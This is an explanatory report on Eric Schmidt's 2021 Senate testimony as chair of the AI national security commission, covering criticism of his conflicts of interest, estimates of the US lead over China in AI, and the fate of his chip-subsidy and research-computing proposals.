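# Eric Schmidt's February 2021 Senate Armed Services testimony on AI and China

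## What was the hearing, and for whom was Schmidt speaking?

On 23 February 2021, Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about emerging technologies and competition with China. At the time, he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or "the Commission"), a temporary body that Congress had created to advise it on AI and national security. The Commission's final report was due on 1 March, and Schmidt used the hearing to preview it. He argued that the United States needed to spend more on research and chip-making, run a national technology strategy from the White House, and change how the Pentagon buys software and weapons.

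The official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022), contains both Schmidt's written statement and a transcript of his spoken testimony. The written statement, *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021), called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis". He never used that phrase aloud, and his spoken opening was milder, saying he was "worried that we do not understand the competitive threat from China".

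### The hearing

Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the hearing, which began at 9:32 a.m. and lasted two and a quarter hours. It was the committee's first open hearing since the new Senate had organised itself. Schmidt testified alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle, a retired Air Force general who headed the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence contractors. Reed asked them which technologies would shape security and prosperity, what would speed up or slow down their military use, and how the United States stood in the global competition. He also asked for specific changes that the committee or the Pentagon could make. Eighteen senators, including Reed, then asked questions, most in five-minute turns and some by video link.

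A good deal of that time went to subjects on which Schmidt said little, including Russian hacking. Senators Shaheen, Blumenthal, Gillibrand and King all asked about it or about the SolarWinds attack, which investigators had discovered about two months earlier. In that attack, Russian operatives entered federal agencies and companies through tampered updates to widely used network software. Smith gave nearly all the answers. He wanted the government to state which actions by other countries would bring consequences, and he suggested that Congress decide when companies must report attacks. He and King also discussed a gap in legal authority. The National Security Agency may monitor foreign networks but not domestic ones, and the attackers had worked through data centres inside the United States.

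Schmidt spoke once on the subject, telling Gillibrand that the weaknesses in the nation's infrastructure were well known and "we have chosen not to fix them". He said the military encrypted its data and used proper authentication keys, while many other parts of the federal government did not. Other exchanges were even further from his brief, including a long one about interference with GPS signals and another about whether Microsoft used Chinese circuit boards.

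### The Commission, and how its advice could become law

Congress established the Commission in 2018 through that year's defence policy law. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, reminded Schmidt during her questions that it had begun with legislation she introduced. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that later sued the Commission, its task was to review advances in AI and related technologies and make recommendations to Congress and the president. In a Hoover Institution interview, Schmidt described a bipartisan body with "a pretty broad set of questions to ask" and plenty of money and staff. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included academics, technologists and, as EPIC pointed out, executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defence contracts.

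The Commission could only make recommendations. The Pentagon or the White House could carry out some of them by its own decision, but the rest needed a law. For defence matters, that is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Legislators and their staff turn a recommendation into legal text, and the Senate and House armed services committees each draft a bill. Each chamber passes its own version, negotiators settle on a single text, both chambers vote again and the president signs it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for six decades, which makes it attractive for provisions that might not pass as separate bills.

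Even then, Congress may not provide the money. An authorisation permits a programme and its spending, but the money comes from an appropriation, usually in a separate law that different committees write. Those committees can provide less than the authorised sum, or nothing. At the hearing, Senator Mark Kelly began to say that Congress had appropriated about $10 billion for chip manufacturing, then corrected himself and said it had authorised that sum. Senator Tom Cotton, who had worked on a related bill the year before, said he and his colleagues were still "trying to get money for it".

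Congress had already partly acted on one of the Commission's proposals. In March 2020 the Commission proposed a National AI Research Resource, a public service that would give researchers subsidised computing power and data. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 created a task force to produce a roadmap for it within 18 months of its members' appointment. Building the resource would need further legislation.

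The committee's reach was also limited because tax credits and immigration belong to other committees. So in writing, Schmidt asked the senators to "seriously consider adopting" every recommendation within their own remit and to press their colleagues elsewhere to do the same. At the hearing, he proposed without these qualifications that they adopt the Commission's recommendations.

### "In my personal capacity"

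In his written statement, Schmidt gave his views "in my personal capacity", though its title page identifies him both as co-founder of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, and as chair of the Commission. The official record lists him under Schmidt Futures alone. Reed introduced him by his government posts, mistakenly calling him co-chair of the Commission. In his spoken opening, Schmidt left out the personal-capacity line. He told the senators, "I am the chairman of the National Security Commission on AI," and thanked them for having asked for its report.

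At the Senate hearing, listeners had to rely on Schmidt's wording to tell the Commission's positions from his own. He "strongly" endorsed the Commission's proposal for a White House technology council, but said that he himself had suggested a plan for industry to build 5G networks on military radio spectrum. When he told Ernst that "we believe" the United States was one or two years ahead of China in AI, he did not specify who "we" were. His role was much clearer less than three weeks later, when Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that they had come on behalf of all the commissioners.

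Schmidt also drew on his time as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leadership. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the panel in March 2016 and made Schmidt its chair while he was still on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jonathan Guyer reported in the *American Prospect* that Schmidt visited about 100 military installations in that post. Several of his anecdotes at the hearing came from these trips, including one about a sailor on a minesweeper who found the mine two-thirds of the time.

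Schmidt Futures, which dates from 2017 according to the Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*, funds people and projects, some of them within government. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that Schmidt assembled a group in 2020 to develop China technology policy for the incoming Biden administration. So by the time of the hearing, he was advising the government through an official body while funding policy work outside it.

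### Google and Project Maven

Two Republican senators asked Schmidt what position he had taken when Google, his former company, fell out with the Pentagon over Project Maven. The project, which began in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage that analysts would otherwise have to find by eye. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, military leaders have since credited it with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets. Google won a $17 million subcontract. When its role became public in 2018, thousands of employees objected and about a dozen resigned, and that June the company said it would not renew the subcontract.

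Dan Sullivan of Alaska told the witnesses that tech workers were free to refuse the Pentagon, so long as they did not then help the Chinese Communist Party. Schmidt replied: "I did not agree with the Google decisions on Maven, et cetera." He had worked for the Defense Department for five years through the innovation board, he said, so his view was clear, and Google's conduct was "probably an aberration" in the industry. (The printed record also gives Schmidt an earlier answer in this exchange, praising young service members. Sullivan turns to him for his view only afterwards, so the speaker was almost certainly Carlisle.)

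Josh Hawley of Missouri pressed harder, reading out complaints the Pentagon's civilian and military chiefs had made two years before that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military while the company held back from helping the U.S. military. Schmidt at first gave only a general statement of disagreement. When Hawley asked again, Schmidt said, "I disagreed at the time with the decisions at Google." He confirmed that this included the decisions the two officials had complained about, and repeated that he had been "an employee of the DOD" during the period.

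That was true but incomplete. The Pentagon classes its board members as special government employees, who serve part-time or for a limited period. But Schmidt held senior posts at Alphabet through most of the same years. He was its executive chairman when Google took on Maven in 2017, and Defense Innovation Board minutes show him chairing a public meeting that July. He gave up the Alphabet chairmanship in January 2018 but stayed on as a director and technical adviser, so he was on Alphabet's board when Google decided to withdraw from Maven. Guyer dates his departure from Alphabet to June 2019. Some tie seems to have lasted longer. At a Commission event that November, Schmidt gestured to a Google official and a Pentagon general and joked, "I work with and for both of them."

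None of this contradicts his claim to have disagreed, since a director can lose an argument. His later conduct also fits the claim. At that same event, he invited both men to explain how Maven had been more successful than the press had reported. In his testimony, however, he left out that he had been a director of the company whose decisions he was disowning, and neither senator asked about it.

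### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Schmidt also told Sullivan that he had funded "a large number of startups" that were committed to working with the Defense Department. He did not name any of them, and nobody asked him to. Schmidt's interests were harder to see than Smith's and Carlisle's, which were clear from their job titles, but journalists had been writing about Schmidt's since 2019.

The first major investigation, *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a collaboration between ProPublica and *Fortune*, concerned the innovation board. It reported that Schmidt had watched analysts monitor drone video at an air base in Nevada a little more than a year before Google won its Maven subcontract, and that under Defense Secretary James Mattis he had permission to travel anywhere in the department and talk to anyone on all but the most secret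 programmes. Roma Laster, the official responsible for the board's ethics, feared that this access gave one vendor an unfair advantage. She flagged an occasion when Schmidt learned that Amazon supplied the cloud service for a project and asked whether the briefer had considered other providers.

According to a grievance Laster later filed, her boss told her that Schmidt "was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The Pentagon removed her from the board in November 2017 and denied the grievance. It also denied that Mattis had widened Schmidt's privileges, and Mattis's former press secretary said that every member needed full access to do the job. Schmidt declined to be interviewed. A person close to the board told the reporters that Schmidt had been unaware of Google's involvement in Maven, and Guyer records Schmidt's statement that he had no part in winning the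 contract. The reporting establishes that Schmidt had unusual access, but not that he used it to get Google the contract.

Guyer's own investigation covered Rebellion Defense, a startup that sells AI software to the military. Schmidt's venture capital firm invested in it a month after he left Alphabet, and he joined its board. The company had pitched itself to investors as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'", and its website linked Schmidt's photograph to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board. Two of the people Guyer quotes work for Oracle and Yelp, both old adversaries of Google, but the evidence for the investment and the board seat does not rely on their statements.

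Much of what outsiders know about the Commission's internal workings comes from EPIC's lawsuit, which sought its records and access to its meetings. A month before the hearing, EPIC (2021) announced that it had obtained emails showing Schmidt's close relationships with members of Congress. The records also showed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long. Guyer found that most commissioners' forms were between 7 and 11 pages. Schmidt declined to speak to Guyer. Work, the vice chair, said that members watched for conflicts at their meetings and kept discussion away from "particular commercial interests".

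The fullest official complaint came after the Commission had closed. Senator Elizabeth Warren had attended the 2021 hearing, though the record contains no question from her. In December 2022 she wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2022) published, that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest": the Commission urged more federal spending on AI, and he and his business partners had invested over $2 billion in AI companies. Drawing on press investigations, among them one by the news site Protocol, she listed three holdings:

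- Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for up to $950 million in contracts. That figure was a ceiling on possible orders, not money paid.
- Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA while Schmidt chaired the Commission.
- Beacon, a freight logistics company that uses AI, in which he had invested personally. He had disclosed this stake to the government, Warren acknowledged, but the public learned of its connection to his official work only later.

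Warren also summarised the rules, which require special government employees to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that may affect the financial interests they report. Taking part anyway is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under federal ethics regulations, "particular" matters are decisions that focus on specific parties or a discrete group of them, not broad policy. Advice to double the federal AI research budget probably counts as broad policy, whereas a decision on a Rebellion contract would not. Schmidt could therefore have followed every rule and still stood to gain from his own recommendations. Warren did not establish that he had broken any rule. She asked the Pentagon whether it had granted him any waivers or told him to recuse himself, and she wanted Congress to hold such advisers to the same ethics laws as other federal employees.

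Another criticism concerned Schmidt's investments linked to China. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, from the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund with links to China in 2019, while he chaired the Commission. Quartz reported that the money went to a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. The sum is small relative to Schmidt's fortune, and the indirect stake gave him no evident control over any Chinese firm, but the investment is in tension with the disapproval of Google's China work that he expressed to Hawley. A separate investigation by the group, *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, argued that his investments could also benefit from the semiconductor subsidies he had helped to shape.

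When the Commission disbanded in 2021, Schmidt turned its work into a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He still chaired it in June 2025, when Goldman (2025) found him at the centre of the project's AI exposition in Washington, among technology executives, politicians and uniformed Army officers.

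## How far ahead of China did Schmidt say the United States was, and has that held up?

Schmidt told the senators that the United States was one or two years ahead of China in AI. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the lead at four to ten months, at least for the language models that now dominate the field. That is a smaller lead than he described, but China has not overtaken the United States, which he warned could happen.

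### What he claimed

Schmidt gave no figure for the lead in his written statement. He wrote that China was "an AI peer" in some areas of research and application, and already more technically advanced in certain applications, which he did not name. He also wrote that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within the next decade, that is, by early 2031.

Schmidt put the American lead at "one or two years", and "not five or ten", in a spoken reply to Senator Ernst, who had asked how the Pentagon's AI strategy compared with China's goals. Before giving the estimate, he cautioned that "it is hard to know what China is doing internally" and referred her to a classified report. He did not explain how he had arrived at the estimate. Ernst took it as a warning and said that five to ten years would be a much more comfortable margin.

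A week later, on the day the Commission released its final report, Schmidt said he had been expressing his own opinion and not necessarily the Commission's (O'Brien, 2021, *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise*, Associated Press). Fox Business reprinted the story under the headline "Former Google CEO: China is winning AI race", although the only estimate in the story was that the United States was ahead.

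### Why he thought the lead was fragile

Schmidt told Ernst that China had announced it wanted to lead the world in all aspects of AI by 2030, and was pursuing this "relentlessly" through education, investment and its companies. He also mentioned civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. He said AI knowledge therefore "presumably" passed back and forth within China's military in a way that it did not in the United States, but he gave no example. The 2030 goal is better evidence of China's ambition than of its ability. Later in the hearing, Schmidt told Senator Kelly that China had been trying for 30 years to catch up with Taiwan's leading chipmaker and still had not.

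In his written testimony, Schmidt also argued that the first country to develop and deploy a technology gains advantages that make it hard for others to catch up, especially where network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. His example was telecommunications, where he saw a "winner-take-all dynamic".

In his spoken testimony, Schmidt made a different argument, about open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. He told Ernst that anything invented in the open-source AI world "will immediately be adopted by China".

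These two arguments are in some tension, because being first is worth less if a rival can copy an invention immediately. They are compatible if they apply to different things. A country may copy an algorithm in weeks and still struggle to replace an existing phone network. Language models have so far been more like the algorithm. American companies have reached each new level of capability first, and Chinese developers have followed, usually within a year.

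### Face recognition, payments and health data

Senator Sullivan asked where each country had the advantage. Schmidt answered that China was "well ahead" in face recognition because of how it surveils its citizens, and that its technology was "generations ahead of what is possible in the West". He also put China extremely far ahead in electronic commerce and mobile payments, and mentioned its plans for a digital currency. He was more tentative about health data, saying some people believed that weak privacy rights would let China assemble very large medical databases and make discoveries from them.

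The face-recognition claim was too strong if he meant accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests algorithms that developers from many countries submit. In its 2019 results for searching large collections of photographs, the Japanese company NEC had the most accurate algorithm on many measures. Chinese firms such as Yitu also performed well, as did Microsoft. A Chinese firm may have had a better system that it didn't submit, but the results don't show a Chinese lead of several generations.

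Brad Smith of Microsoft gave Sullivan a different answer, saying that China was doing better at deployment, meaning the broad adoption and use of AI. Developers can improve a system with the data its users produce, so early adoption can become a technical advantage. Smith attributed China's success partly to government leadership and partly to its entrepreneurs, and said that Americans "quite rightly" refused some of China's uses of AI. He still saw American universities and the commercial technology sector as considerable advantages.

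Smith's account fits Schmidt's examples fairly well. China's cameras and payment apps stood out for how many people they reached, and reaching that many people does not require better algorithms than those in American laboratories.

### What "years ahead" can mean

Schmidt did not say what he was measuring. The usual method is to see how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score on the same tests, but this can give more than one answer. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 100 in September. The Chinese model matched the January model's score eight months later, but 100 was the best American score until June, so the lag could also be counted as three months.

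A large lead in computing power can come with only a small lead in performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released about two months later in 2025. Epoch labels its computation estimates for both models speculative. On its combined index of test results, Grok 4 scored 147 and Qwen3-Max scored 145.

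Neither measure covers use. A country with slightly weaker models could benefit more from AI if its companies and public services adopted them faster.

### The measurements of 2025 and 2026

Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. From 2023 to December 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in the spring of 2024, before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was 14 months old by then. The peak is within Schmidt's range of one to two years, but the average is well below it. The index begins in 2023, so it cannot show whether he was right in 2021.

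In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

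p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. The testers fit these values to all the results at once, which lets them compare models across subjects as different as mathematics and software engineering. On this scale, DeepSeek scored 800 and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

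DeepSeek's own figures were more favorable, putting the model level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a private CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train it on the answers by accident, but they cannot easily do either with a test they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by more on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

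The gap seems to have narrowed in mid-2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model, released in June, level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

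It was an overstatement to call the American lead "erased". In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly below the leading American models in cyber capabilities, though better than GLM-5.2. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

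Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now," meaning that a one-month lag represents a larger difference in ability than before because AI is improving faster. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about nine points ahead of Qwen3-Max on its index. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points. The gap was nearly the same size, but it now amounted to only four months.

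Some published estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford University's AI Index had already reported a gap of under 2% for February 2025, based on a website where users vote for the better of two answers, so the three estimates cannot form a single trend. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay, because strong models score close together near the top of an easy test.

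The trend may since have reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The causes it listed included American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Open-weight models

When discussing open source, Schmidt expected China to adopt whatever others published. But the leading American companies now keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while most leading Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

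As a result, the best open-weight models are now Chinese. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's August 2025 open model scored 140, five points below one that Alibaba had released the month before. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Kimi K3 then outdid it on the cyber tests. China's strength is also spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

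According to the German broadcaster DW, American limits on chip exports helped push Chinese firms towards open models built on "good enough" technology. Price is part of these models' appeal. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

So published AI technology now flows out of China as well as into it, and American companies can build on Chinese models at little cost. China still learns from the United States, even without published models to copy. Mowshowitz thought that Kimi K3 was "somewhat distilled", and if he is right, keeping a model closed slows the diffusion Schmidt described but does not stop it.

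### Is it a race?

Schmidt called the rivalry a contest "of values as well as investments". Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who directed the watchdog Tech Inquiry, objected to that framing in the story Fox Business reprinted. He said the Commission had no members from human rights groups or the technology industry's rank and file, which made it easier to present AI policy as "democracy versus authoritarianism" and avoid harder subjects, such as the use of AI on the US–Mexico border. He also thought the executives on the Commission had a commercial motive, because their companies did not want significant regulation or antitrust enforcement.

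In the same story, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for American leadership. She said another country would fill any gap left by the United States and its allies, who would then lose the chance to set standards for responsible use. Andrew Moore, a commissioner who ran Google's cloud AI business, argued that the United States had to build technology that preserved Western values while preparing for a world in which "not everyone is doing that".

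These replies give a reason to compete, but they do not address Poulson's complaint about what the framing leaves out. The Commission did address domestic surveillance by asking Congress to require human rights assessments of new federal AI systems used on Americans, but it did not propose the binding limits that activists wanted. Schmidt's position was also less absolute than the word "race" implies, since his written statement allowed for cooperation with China "in areas of mutual interest".

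### How Schmidt's view changed

In August 2020, six months before the hearing, Schmidt warned that Chinese leadership in AI could spread "high-tech authoritarianism". He said that without action, Americans would ask "in 10 or 20 years" how they had missed it (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*).

His estimate of the lead stayed steady for several years and then fell quickly. In December 2024 he told ABC's *This Week* that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

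By then he was also becoming warier of an all-out race. In 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a crash government programme to build AI far beyond human ability, arguing that China would see it as a threat and might sabotage it. They still wanted the United States to compete hard in chips and military AI.

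That August, in a *New York Times* essay, Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu criticised Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI. They wrote that the United States risked falling behind because China was concentrating on using existing technology. Smith had made a similar point to Sullivan in 2021.

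## What became of his proposals on chips, research and immigration?

Schmidt got most of what he wanted on chips. In 2022 Congress passed subsidies of about the size he had mentioned to the senators and a smaller tax credit than he had proposed. In 2025 it raised the credit most of the way to his figure. His proposals on research, technology policy and immigration did less well. Researchers now have a public AI computing service, but it is small. Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump put technology policy under a council led by the vice president, and Congress dropped the main proposal on high-skilled immigration.

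### The request on chips

In his written statement, Schmidt warned that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources", particularly Taiwan, for the most advanced chips. He wanted a strategy to keep the country at least two chip generations ahead of China. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology, such as the move from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips, that fits more transistors into the same area.

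Schmidt asked Congress to give US and allied companies grants and a 40% refundable tax credit for building chip factories in the United States. Because the credit would be refundable, the government would pay it in full even if a company owed less than that in tax. He also asked for another $12 billion over five years for research, development and infrastructure.

Eight months earlier, Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Doris Matsui, a Democrat, had also proposed a refundable 40% credit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020). Their credit would have fallen to 30% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, then ended. Schmidt mentioned no phase-out in his statement. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 authorised federal grants for chip factories but left out the credit.

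### What the senators asked about chips

Senator Cotton asked how far American technology companies relied on Chinese suppliers. Schmidt replied that the serious reliance was on Taiwan, for semiconductors. Cotton thought this especially dangerous because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and he wanted some production moved "out of striking range". Schmidt recalled that Congress had supported a chip research consortium, SEMATECH, in the 1980s. "We were in this business. We got out of the business," he said, and the country now had to get back in and stay two generations ahead of China.

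Taiwan and South Korea, not the United States, held a two-generation lead over China in chipmaking. Intel was about one generation behind the Taiwanese company TSMC, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was perhaps one generation behind Intel.

Senator Kelly, whose state of Arizona was due to get a TSMC factory, noted that TSMC could make 5-nanometre chips and that, as he understood it, Intel could not. Schmidt called the grant programme in the NDAA "a very good first step" but said it was not enough. He said TSMC was already working on 3-nanometre chips, which were supposed to arrive within 12 to 18 months. They took about 22 months. He attributed the company's lead to years of precision, learning and proprietary innovation. Gaining that experience takes much longer than subsidising a factory. Schmidt still wanted incentives to close the gap, and he thought it critical that chips for the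 military be made in the United States.

Senator King asked whether the proposals amounted to "Industrial Policy 2.0", in which the government would choose industries to support. Schmidt conceded, "yes, it is industrial policy, but can we not call it that?" He said that getting everyone to work towards the same few goals mattered more than the money. But he thought $50 billion might be "the right tradeoff" if it solved the semiconductor problem, and he wanted to have that debate.

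Senator Blumenthal gave a more immediate reason to act. He said that a chip shortage was already threatening car production and that a medical company in Connecticut had begged him for help. The shortage probably won more votes for the subsidies than any testimony did, because it affected employers in many states at once.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

The Senate passed a $52 billion chip package in June 2021, less than four months after the hearing. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and Biden signed the final CHIPS and Science Act that August. The act both authorized and funded chip spending, whereas Congress had previously only authorized it.

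The law set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, mostly as grants, and created a 25% tax credit that companies could take as a cash payment. Foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung could claim the credit, as Schmidt had wanted. The law also provided $13 billion for research, slightly more than the $12 billion he had proposed, with $11 billion going through the Commerce Department and $2 billion through the Pentagon. It also funded work on advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit and which he had named as a priority.

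박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, reported for the South Korean site iNews24 that the credit rose from 25% to 35% in 2025. The increase was part of that July's tax law and applies to factories and equipment that come into use from 2026.

For a plant that costs $10 billion, all of it spent on qualifying buildings and equipment, Schmidt's 40% credit would have given the company $4 billion. The original 25% credit gave it $2.5 billion, and the current 35% credit gives it $3.5 billion. If the company owes only $1 billion in tax, it receives the remaining $2.5 billion of the current credit in cash. The company must also subtract the credit from the costs it can later deduct from its taxable profits, which somewhat reduces the benefit. At the 21% corporate rate, losing $3.5 billion in deductions adds about $0.7 billion to its taxes over the following years.

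In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid into a purchase of Intel shares. This gave the government about a tenth of the company, and Intel received no money beyond what it had already been promised. The same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run the main chip research centre. Schmidt's research request, which Congress had met in full, was therefore the part of his plan that the Trump administration disrupted most.

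### Will the credit survive?

Under current law, companies must start construction by 31 December 2026 to qualify. On 19 November, Kelly and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years. According to 박, the leaders of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee had said in August that they would pursue an extension. Since the law passed, companies have announced more than 160 projects in 30 states, with planned investment of over $825 billion, though some of the factories would have gone ahead without a subsidy.

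Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to run until 2032. He argues that factories take years to plan and build, so a long guarantee attracts more new investment than a brief increase in the rate. He thinks the administration's tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, and the credit makes the investment affordable. He also pointed out that China's latest state chip fund, about $47.5 billion, is larger than the entire American grant programme.

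In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argued that Congress should let the credit expire because it has become a subsidy for data centres and the AI boom. Demand for AI chips is far higher than when the law passed, which weakens the case for paying companies to expand. It weakens the security case less, because high demand alone does not determine whether companies build in Arizona or Taiwan.

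The United States has made progress in bringing advanced chip production onshore. TSMC's first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometre chips, an improved form of the 5-nanometre technology Kelly had asked about, in late 2024. Intel began producing its own 2-nanometre-class chips in Arizona the following year. But TSMC still introduces its newest technology in Taiwan, and it had to send its first advanced AI chips from Arizona there for packaging.

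### The "two generations" goal

The Biden administration later rejected Schmidt's way of setting the target for the US lead in chips. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

The export controls of October 2022 put this into practice by restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced logic chips, at roughly 14 to 16 nanometres and below. Because these limits were fixed, the gap could grow as the leading chipmakers advanced, whereas a two-generation rule would let China buy better equipment with each advance.

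The Trump administration partly returned to the policy of keeping a relative lead over China in chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weakened Nvidia chip to China by saying the country would get only the company's "fourth best". In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, but not sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

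Schmidt, however, was talking about generations of manufacturing technology, not of products. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with versions of the same 5-nanometre-class technology. Selling China the older H200 can therefore give it a good deal of computing power without teaching it how to make such chips.

By Schmidt's measure, the goal was roughly met by the end of 2025. TSMC and Intel were producing 2-nanometre-class chips, while SMIC's best chips were between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations. This was largely due to restrictions on equipment, above all the Dutch government's refusal to let China buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. That ban began in 2019, before the subsidies.

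Congress may now tighten the rules on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for stronger limits on sales of advanced chips. Committee members want the limits included in the year-end defence package.

### Computing power for researchers

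Schmidt worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the largest AI breakthroughs. His remedy was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the computing and data service that the Commission had proposed in 2020. He wanted it to be a partnership of public and private providers.

In its January 2023 report, the task force that Congress had already created asked for $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and data. Congress did not provide that sum. Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, started a pilot in January 2024 with contributions from other agencies and companies. NSF reported that by September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners.

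The pilot had been due to end in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF began looking for an operator with a call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). It chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with partners at the University of Texas at Austin (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

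That is $7 million a year, against the $55 million to $65 million that the task force wanted for the same job. Agencies, universities and companies provide the computing itself in addition to that money. The service helps laboratories that could not otherwise afford to train a modest model, but it is far too small to solve the problem Schmidt had described, which was that universities could not compete with the leading AI companies.

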